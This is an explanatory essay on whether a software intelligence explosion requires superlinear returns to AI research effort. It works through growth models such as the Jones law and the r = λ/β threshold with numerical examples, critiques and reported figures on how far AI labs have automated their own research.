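# Whether a software intelligence explosion needs superlinear returns to research effort

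## The feedback loop and three meanings of "explosion"

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, and progress then becomes very fast even though the hardware stays the same. Each improvement makes the AI systems better researchers, or lets more of them run at once, and they then find further improvements. The loop alone does not determine how fast progress is, because improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The question is therefore whether an explosion needs superlinear returns to research effort, meaning that doubling all the research effort spent so far more than doubles the quality of the software.

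Whether a software intelligence explosion needs superlinear returns to research effort depends on what counts as an explosion. Progress that keeps speeding up after AI has taken over the research needs superlinear returns. A period of very fast progress can happen without them, because replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones could make software improve many times faster, even if progress later slowed. Growth to infinity by a fixed date, which some models produce and mathematicians call a singularity, roughly requires returns to stay clearly superlinear however good the software becomes.

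The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

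Good's argument leaves out the difficulty of the next improvement. A machine can be twice as good at research as its predecessor and still take longer over the next step if that step is three times as hard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues raise this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something the machines cannot supply.

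*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gives a toy numerical example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the two researchers need three months and the four that follow need four and a half, so progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling is quicker still if the difficulty keeps rising at that slower rate. Good's premises hold in both cases, so they don't determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

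### Software, compute and full automation

Software in this debate means nearly everything about an AI system except the chips: the neural network's design, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a long task. Compute is the calculating capacity of the hardware. Some software improvements save compute, and others let AI systems do things no earlier system could. To put both on one scale, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as halving the compute needed to run the AI would. The software level is then the amount of useful research work that AI systems do per unit of compute.

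That scale is easier to define than to use. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody yet knows how best to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability.

The main reason to hold compute fixed is that new chips take a long time to produce. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less. New chip designs take many months to manufacture in quantity, and new factories take years to build. If software alone could drive an explosion, it would not have to wait for new chips or factories. Eth and Davidson add a political reason. Most proposals for governing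 AI rely on tracking chips, and fast enough software improvements would make the number of chips a poor guide to what AI systems can do. Companies would in fact keep buying hardware, so the fixed-compute case leaves out one source of speed.

Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and the test is whether they could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Cunningham and colleagues also require that the AI cost no more than the people it would replace. They point out that even when AI could do these jobs, companies might keep humans in them because of regulation or slow adoption.

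Chan and colleagues estimate that the workforce available at that point could be equivalent to 20 million human researchers. They divide the number of tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day, on the order of ten trillion, by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems used to do a day's worth of human work on a set of research tasks. If the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten, the estimate could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. It also assumes that the first AI systems to match human experts will cost about as much to run as today's do, and they may not. Eth and Davidson consider systems that must "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

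The new workforce, whatever its size, produces an initial speed-up, which is how many times faster software improves just after full automation than just before it. How the pace changes after that is a separate question, and most of the confusion about explosions comes from conflating the two.

The state of any technology depends on all the work people have put into it so far, so a company that doubles its research staff does not immediately get software twice as good. Davidson and colleagues therefore measure research effort cumulatively, so that 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people working for a year. If 100 people have worked in a field for ten years, its cumulative effort is 1,000 person-years. If the staff then doubles to 200, effort per year doubles at once, but cumulative effort takes another five years to double. In what follows, returns to research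 means returns to cumulative effort. These returns are usually written as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of the software level is its proportional increase per unit of time. As the growth rate rises, the doubling time gets shorter. Something that grows by the same amount every year has a falling growth rate, because that amount is a shrinking share of the total. Exponential growth adds a larger amount each year, but its doubling time stays the same. Acceleration here means growth faster than exponential. Davidson and colleagues give the historical example of the human population, which grew from about 200 million in the year 0 to about 6.4 billion in 2000. The other rows of the table are invented examples,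 each starting with a doubling that takes a year.

| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months |
| Exponential | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Faster than exponential | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months | 3.8 months |
| Human population | 1,100 years | 660 years | 140 years | 60 years | 40 years |

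Many growth paths fall between the first two rows. For example, software whose doublings take 12, 13 and then 14 months is decelerating, but it still improves far faster than it would under linear growth.

### Accelerating, compressed and infinite progress

Writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean at least three things, and a process can fit one meaning without fitting another. The curves below all start from software doubling every six months before full automation, which was Eth and Davidson's rough estimate for AI software in early 2025.

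Eth and Davidson define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress after full automation, with hardware held constant. Each doubling must take less time than the one before, but the definition sets no minimum speed. For example, the doublings after full automation might take 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 months, at which point the software reaches the best level the hardware permits and stops improving. Progress would have accelerated for 25 months. But few people living through it would have called it an explosion, because no twelve-month stretch would have contained even three doublings, compared with two a year beforehand.

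Other writers use "explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into a short time. A footnote to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* allows for an explosion without acceleration, in which replacing humans with AI makes progress much faster but the pace then stops rising. It sets no minimum speed, since any cut-off would be arbitrary. A natural measure is how many years of progress at the old pace fit into one year. Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes two weeks and each later one takes 10% longer than the last. The growth rate falls throughout, but the software still doubles 13 times in the first year, making it about 8,000 times better. That progress would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. This curve fails Eth and Davidson's test from the second doubling onwards, but it would be much more alarming to live through than the other curve.

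The term's meaning varies even within a single essay. The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the software version as "rapid and accelerating", which is stricter than the footnote's definition. Chan and colleagues also require both speed and acceleration. They describe years of advances happening in months or less, and they treat self-sustaining acceleration as a necessary condition.

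Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The two are easy to confuse because simple models often produce both. In the faster version of Eth and Davidson's toy example, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The whole infinite series takes eight months, by which time the software has doubled infinitely often. This happens only if the three-quarters ratio holds forever. Physical limits would break the pattern in any real system, but progress would still have accelerated until then.

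Defining an explosion as infinity in finite time implies little about the speed of progress over any period that people would care about. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months and each later one is 1% shorter than the last. The doubling times add up to fifty years, at which point the curve reaches a singularity. But for the first twenty-five years, doublings never come more than twice as fast as at the start, so the singularity would be a poor guide to planning for at least a generation. The one firm link between the definitions is that a curve must accelerate at some point to reach infinity by a finite date. If its growth rate never rises, it stays at or below an exponential, which is finite on every date.

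### How much AI research AI does now

By late 2026 the loop was partly closed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by September built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every eight-hour workday of human labour, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of labour by agents, which are AI systems that work through tasks by themselves. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

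Anthropic's figures, as Chan and colleagues report them, point the same way. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research, and the share of code mostly measures engineering. A broader measure, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

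The effect of this on the pace of progress is harder to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. There are several possible reasons for the gap between the two figures. Employees may overestimate the help they get, other parts of the research may slow the work down, and staff developed the scored models partly with older, weaker assistants. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason matters most,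 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not seem close to replacing all of its research scientists and engineers. The speed-up so far therefore came without full automation, with humans still directing the work. In a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback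 loop was too weak to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or compute, though it was getting stronger.

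## What superlinear returns to cumulative effort means

The speed of the feedback loop depends on how much software improves as research on it accumulates. This relationship exists with or without AI, and it is easiest to see without the loop. Suppose that people do all the research and better software adds nothing to the workforce.

In the simplest model, the software level equals x^a, where x is cumulative effort and a is a fixed exponent. The units are arbitrary, so one unit of effort can stand for all the research up to some starting date.

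| Cumulative effort | Software level if a = 0.5 | If a = 1 | If a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Doubling the effort multiplies the software level by 2^a, so a is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative effort doubles. With a = 0.5, returns are sublinear. Doubling the software level takes four times the effort, and the 101st unit of effort adds only 0.05 to the level, compared with 1 for the first unit. With a = 1, every unit adds the same amount. With a = 1.5, returns are superlinear. Doubling the software level takes only 59% more effort, and the 101st unit adds about 15.

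### The Jones law

Most growth models in this debate don't assume such a curve directly. They start from a rule for the pace of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and the curve follows from the rule. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which the software level A rises, L is the number of people doing research at that moment, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

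The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes". People who work on the same subject at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) represents "fishing out", the tendency for improvements to get harder to find as research proceeds. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easily fooled fish in the shallows go first, and each later catch takes longer. Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a constant staff, each doubling of the software level A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth would be exponential with a constant staff if β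 were 0, but when β is above 0, the growth rate falls unless the staff grows.

The Jones law gives the speed of progress at each moment. To find the level that research has reached, collect the A terms on one side, so that A^(β − 1) dA = δ × L^λ dt, and then integrate both sides over time:

A^β = A₀^β + β × δ × E

A₀ is the starting level, and E is effective effort, the total of L^λ over time, which discounts cumulative effort for duplicated work. Once software is far above its starting level, A₀ hardly matters and A grows in proportion to E^(1/β). The exponent a in the simple model is therefore 1/β, and the three curves in the table correspond to β = 2, β = 1 and β = 2/3.

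### Harder ideas with superlinear returns

If β is between 0 and 1, ideas get harder to find, but returns to effective effort are still superlinear because the exponent 1/β is above 1. This sounds like a contradiction because people use "diminishing returns" to mean both that ideas get harder to find and that returns to effort are sublinear.

Suppose each new idea makes software 10% better. If each idea also takes 10% more effort to find than the last, effort and software quality grow at the same rate, so returns are linear. If each idea takes only 8% more effort than the last, returns are superlinear, with β at about 0.8. If each takes 21% more, β is 2, and making the software twice as good requires four times the cumulative effort. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, but returns are superlinear only when the effort per idea rises by a smaller percentage than the software improves.

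Eth and Davidson's toy example from earlier works the same way. β was about 1.6 when each doubling of efficiency needed three times as many papers as the last, and about 0.6 when each needed one and a half times as many.

Superlinear returns do not by themselves make the percentage growth rate rise. If β = 0.8 and a team of constant size has software at level 1 after its first year, the level after t years is t^1.25, which is 5.7 after four years and 32 after sixteen. The level is rising by 1.8 a year at the four-year mark and by 2.5 a year at the sixteen-year mark, but the growth rate falls from 31% a year to 8%, and each doubling takes 74% longer than the last. Progress therefore appears to speed up on an ordinary graph and to slow down on a logarithmic one, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes.

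The growth rate falls because the team stays the same size while each doubling takes more effort than the last. Doubling times get shorter only if the workforce grows faster than the effort required per doubling. The feedback loop might make the workforce grow that fast.

### Duplicated work

When researchers duplicate each other's work, the gain from extra effort depends on whether it comes from more people or more years. With β still at 0.8 and λ at 0.5, imagine a field in which 100 people have worked for ten years, or 1,000 person-years. If the same 100 people work another ten years, cumulative effort and effective effort both double, and software improves by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4.

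Suppose the field instead expands to 1,000 people for a single year, which also adds 1,000 person-years. Ten times the staff makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, so the year adds 32% to effective effort, and software improves by about 41%.

In a more typical field, staff grows by a steady percentage every year. Over a long period, cumulative effort then doubles each time staff does. Each doubling raises effective effort by a factor of only 2^0.5, and software by 2^0.625, or about 1.5. The exponent 0.625 is Davidson's r, which in general equals λ/β. Software can therefore rise superlinearly with effective effort, as its 1.25 power, even when r is below 1. For the loop, r is what matters, because a growing population of AI researchers would be working in parallel. Superlinear returns therefore means r above 1, after the discount for duplication.

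The ratio also determines how fast software can keep improving when the research staff grows at a steady rate. For the growth rate in Jones's formula to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If the staff grows by 20% a year, software growth settles at λ/β times 20%, which is 12.5% with these numbers. Forethought notes that models of this type can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Many rival models struggle to explain this. The same relationship allows r to be measured by dividing the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the research effort.

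Some papers also reduce r because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people or AI systems to think. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) multiply λ by α, the share of progress that comes from thinking. Their median assumptions correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The exponent 1/β is then 4, but r is only 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 1.2. An estimate of β alone is therefore little help in determining which side of the threshold AI software is on.

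### The case for diminishing returns

In the simple model, a = 1 means that each unit of research adds the same amount to the software level, no matter how much people already know. This can look like a complete absence of diminishing returns, and therefore like the most optimistic case. Hardly any field of research seems to work that way, so on this reading an intelligence explosion would require AI research to be an exception.

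Thorstad supports this view with figures. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries' spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad accepts that AI researchers might escape one cause of such declines, the difficulty of mastering a growing body of knowledge. But he argues that fishing out would slow them too, because it depends on the problem, not on who works on it.

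This evidence makes it likely that β is above 0, but it does not show that β is above 1. Treating a = 1 as a natural upper limit assumes that each advance adds a fixed amount to the software level. Research advances are more often percentage improvements. A better training method might cut the cost of training by 10% whether training is cheap or expensive. If such methods never got harder to find, β would be 0 and software would grow exponentially with cumulative effort, far faster than when a = 1. Linear returns already include a good deal of fishing out, since each doubling of the software level takes twice as much research effort as the one before.

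Thorstad's leading example, computer chips, fits this reply better than the objection. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Returns were therefore strongly superlinear even though ideas became much harder to find.

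Transistor counts don't measure research labour, though, and they describe chips rather than AI software. Not every field shows superlinear returns, either. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate of about 0.32 for r in the US economy as a whole. The argument from percentages shows only that superlinear returns are an ordinary possibility, so r for AI software still has to be measured.

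It is also uncertain whether returns follow a power law, with one fixed exponent over a long stretch. Forethought argues that they do, partly on the theoretical grounds that people find easier ideas first and each idea brings a proportional gain. The empirical case comes largely from experience curves, which show the cost of a product falling by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But experience curves measure how many units factories have made, not how much research people have done. Eth and Davidson concede that the relationship could be an artefact, and that a mistake here could overturn their whole analysis.

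Thorstad's other objections mostly concern how long favourable returns could last. If one tenth of the work in a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. Researchers may already be close to the best possible versions of some algorithms. Physical limits stop other trends, and transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but growth slowed.

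These are reasons to expect r to fall as software improves, and they count heavily against any forecast of superlinear returns over a vast range, but much less against a forecast for only the next few doublings. The same goes for Thorstad's argument that extraordinary growth claims need extraordinary evidence. He argues against the idea that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through sustained, accelerating growth, which is a far stronger claim than that r is above 1 at the time of full automation.

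Thorstad also warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is correct, but the research workforce compounds as well. With β = 0.2 and no duplication, twenty doublings of software would cut each researcher's contribution to the growth rate sixteen-fold, but in the feedback loop they would also multiply research labour by about a million.

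### How the unit changes the answer

Whether returns are superlinear also depends on how one measures software. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, unintentionally illustrated this in a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He looked at Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64% of the time. Chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially.

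Felten suggests that designing machines might be like chess, in that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. If the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Thorstad finds the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains.

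CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that some of Felten's readers replied that linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in quality. Both descriptions are possible because, as Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and 400 points means 10 to 1. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in strength.

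The same ambiguity affects returns to research. Suppose each doubling of cumulative effort on chess programs adds 150 Elo points. Returns measured in Elo diminish steeply, because each further 150 points takes twice as much effort as the last. But 150 points multiply strength by about 2.4, which is more than the doubling of effort, so returns measured in strength are superlinear. If a doubling of effort added only 100 points, returns would be sublinear on both scales. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten himself later called the numerical measurement of intelligence "fraught with complexity" when it is used to support claims of exponential growth.

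Epoch AI uses a third scale for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, converting each Elo gain into the extra computing time that would have improved the program's play equally. If every doubling of computing time adds about the same number of Elo points, as Felten and Thorstad's examples suggest, then a software change that adds that many points is worth one doubling. The straight line on the Elo chart can therefore be used to convert rating gains into computing time, but it does not show how much research is needed for a software gain worth one doubling.

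Davidson's unit applies the same idea to AI research by rating each improvement by the saving in compute that would help research as much. With this unit, the research workforce after full automation is compute multiplied by the software level, so doubling the software level is by definition equivalent to doubling the workforce. This is why the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

The threshold for acceleration depends on the scale used to measure software. Suppose the software score quadrupled whenever AI systems became able to do twice as much research per unit of compute. Every estimate of r would be twice as high, but acceleration would require r above 2, and actual research capacity would not double any sooner. Whether returns are superlinear is therefore informative about the loop only if the unit of software matches the unit of research labour.

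Felten's concern still applies after the change of unit, but as a claim about λ. Suppose the machine's intelligence is the amount of research labour it supplies. If the pace of research depends only on the logarithm of that labour, each doubling of the workforce adds a fixed amount to the pace, whereas Jones's formula with λ = 0.5 would multiply it by 1.4. The effective λ therefore falls towards 0 as the workforce grows. That could be true of AI research, but chess ratings are weak evidence for it because they measure how well a program plays, not how much a larger workforce speeds up research.

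The labour unit is hard to apply in practice. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that AI training efficiency has been doubling about every six months. They argue that more efficient training also allows more capable models, which are more useful for research than extra copies of the old ones, so they count software as doubling every three months. The research effort is the same in both cases, so r is twice as high with the three-month doubling time as with the six-month one. If r is close to 1, a judgement about how useful the extra capability is could decide whether returns count as superlinear.

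The unit also measures something narrower than intelligence. Thorstad points out that if computers' intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds hard to believe. Research labour can grow without a matching rise in intelligence. Ord says a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", because the growth could come entirely from running more copies of equally capable researchers. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent.

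### Matching the exponents

Ord's paper also uses r, but with a different meaning. If research labour equals compute times software, L in Jones's formula becomes C × A, where C is a fixed amount of compute. The speed of progress is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Ord calls this exponent r, while Davidson's r is λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But their values usually differ. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, Davidson's r is 0.625 and Ord's is 0.7. The exponent a leaves out duplication, so it equals Davidson's r only if λ is 1.

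| λ | β | Exponent a = 1/β | Davidson's r = λ/β | Ord's r = 1 + λ − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

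## What happens when AI does the research

After full automation, better software enlarges the research workforce. Replacing the number of researchers, L, in the Jones law with compute times software, C × A, gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

A higher software level now has two opposing effects. It makes the next improvement harder to find, to the extent of β, and it supplies more labour to look for that improvement, which counts to the extent of λ. With compute fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k. Dividing both sides by A gives

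growth rate = k × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if β is larger, each takes more. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1.

### The three solutions

The equation has an exact solution. Let t be the time since full automation, and let the software level start at 1, so that k is the growth rate at t = 0.

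- If r is below 1, A = (1 + (β − λ)kt)^(1/(β − λ)). Software grows as a power of time.
- If r is exactly 1, A = e^(kt), which is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, A = (1 − (λ − β)kt)^(−1/(λ − β)). The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((λ − β)k), and A passes every finite level before that date.

The table shows what this means for doubling times when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

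| r | Change in growth rate per doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −26% | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 29.3 months | 39.4 months |
| 1 | none | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | +12% | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months | 7.6 months |

The difference between r = 1 and r = 1.2 is small at first. Five doublings take five years with r = 1 and four with r = 1.2. But after nine years, software is 512 times better than at the start with r = 1 and about 29 billion times better with r = 1.2, and the r = 1.2 curve reaches infinity two months later. With r = 0.7, software is only 27 times better after nine years.

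*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that other researchers using the equation interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. If λ and β stay constant, any acceleration ends in a singularity, but Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that under other growth laws, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

The value of r alone determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down, but not how strongly. The exponent λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), so heavy duplication weakens both acceleration and deceleration. With r = 1.2 and λ = 1, the growth rate doubles after six doublings of software. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also give r = 1.2, but duplication and the need for experiments leave labour with an exponent of only 0.3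 in place of λ. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by 3.5%, so the growth rate doubles only after twenty doublings, a million-fold improvement in software.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, r also falls as software improves, so at the median the pace would start to drop long before it had doubled. They also give a more explosive case, with r at 2.5 and the same exponent of 0.3, in which the pace doubles with every five or six doublings of software. An r slightly above 1 could therefore be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth for a long time.

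### Why software must more than double

Davidson and colleagues also explain the threshold without calculus, for feedback loops in general. Suppose a system has absorbed 200 units of input and now produces 20 units of output, 2 of which go back in as new input. Its total input is growing by 1%. Once total input reaches 400, another 1% takes 4 units. If a tenth of output still goes back in, output must have doubled to 40 to keep growth at 1%. If output is 50, total input grows by 1.25% and progress speeds up. If output is 30, total input grows by 0.75% and progress slows down.

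When AI does the research, cumulative research effort produces better software, which supplies the labour for further research. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much effort as the one before, so the workforce must also double for the next doubling to take no longer. With compute fixed, only better software can enlarge the workforce. Doublings therefore speed up only if the software level more than doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

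Duplicated work makes the condition for an explosion stricter. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace of research takes four times the workforce, so the software level must more than quadruple with each doubling of effective effort. That requires β below 0.5, which is equivalent to r above 1.

### Two senses of acceleration

People often say that progress is accelerating when each year adds more than the last. The feedback loop makes that much easier to achieve, but a rising growth rate is a stricter test.

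Without duplication, the software level is E^a, where E is cumulative effort and a is 1/β. The workforce is proportional to the software level, so E rises at a rate proportional to E^a. If a is below 1, the software level eventually grows in proportion to t^(a/(1 − a)), where t is time. When a is between one-half and 1, this exponent is above 1, so the curve bends upwards.

| Exponent a (λ = 1) | Software level over time | Amount added each year | Growth rate |
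|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | grows as t^0.67 | falls | falls |
| 0.5 | straight line | constant | falls |
| 0.7 | grows as t^2.33 | rises | falls |
| 1 | exponential | rises | constant |
| 1.2 | infinite by a fixed date | rises | rises |

A human team of constant size produces a curve proportional to t^a, which bends upwards only if a is above 1. When software supplies its own researchers, a above one-half is enough. In the r = 0.7 case above, software gains 1 unit in the first year and 5.6 units in the tenth, but its annual growth falls from 100% to 21%. People who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether progress is accelerating, depending on whether they measure it by units gained or percentage growth.

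This is also why "fizzle", which suggests that progress stops, can mislead. Epoch AI borrows "foom" and "fizzle" from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra for the outcomes above and below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues use "fizzling out" for any growth slower than exponential. Software with r = 0.7 keeps improving, and in the same example it is 125 times better after twenty years and about 4,200 times better after a century. Only a ceiling would stop it, and a ceiling would also stop software with r above 1. The word fits better when r is very low. At r = 0.2, again without duplication, software grows roughly as the fourth root of time, so making it twice as good takes about sixteen times as long as reaching the present level did.

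### How far superlinear returns are necessary

If compute is fixed, research is fully automated, and λ and β are constant, the growth rate rises if and only if r is above 1, meaning that returns to research effort are superlinear after discounting for duplicated work. The initial speed-up does not require superlinear returns.

If "superlinear returns" means only that 1/β is above 1, without accounting for duplication, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Since λ is at most 1, it can exceed β only if β is below 1. But β can be below 1 and still exceed λ, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, where each doubling of software would take 23% longer than the one before.

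Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the condition as λη > β. The extra exponent η (eta) is the percentage by which research labour per unit of compute rises when the technology level rises by 1%. Davidson measures software directly in research labour, which sets η to 1, but other units need their own value of η.

Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption of full automation, which adds a second condition for growth to accelerate. Research consists of many interdependent tasks, and AI can do a growing share of them. More efficient AI adds labour to the automated tasks, but the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit the pace of research. More capable AI takes over some of those tasks, but a fixed stock of compute then has to cover more of them. Neither kind of progress can replace the other, so the slower one determines whether growth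 accelerates.

The second condition is λμ > (1 − σ)β. Here μ (mu) is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when technology improves by 1%, and σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. In this model the human-only share never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. Superlinear returns to efficiency remain necessary, and superlinear returns to capability become necessary too.

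Treating research tasks separately avoids an odd implication of the simpler loop, that enough weak researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The simple equation may overstate what a growing population of mediocre AI researchers could achieve. It could also understate what AI researchers could achieve if they become better than any human, because it doesn't account for them separately.

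A different objection is to treating λ as constant, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others. Similarly, AI training runs contain calculations that depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

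Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research labour a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work, such as systems that manage teams of AI agents, raise that limit. If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but cannot make it keep rising.

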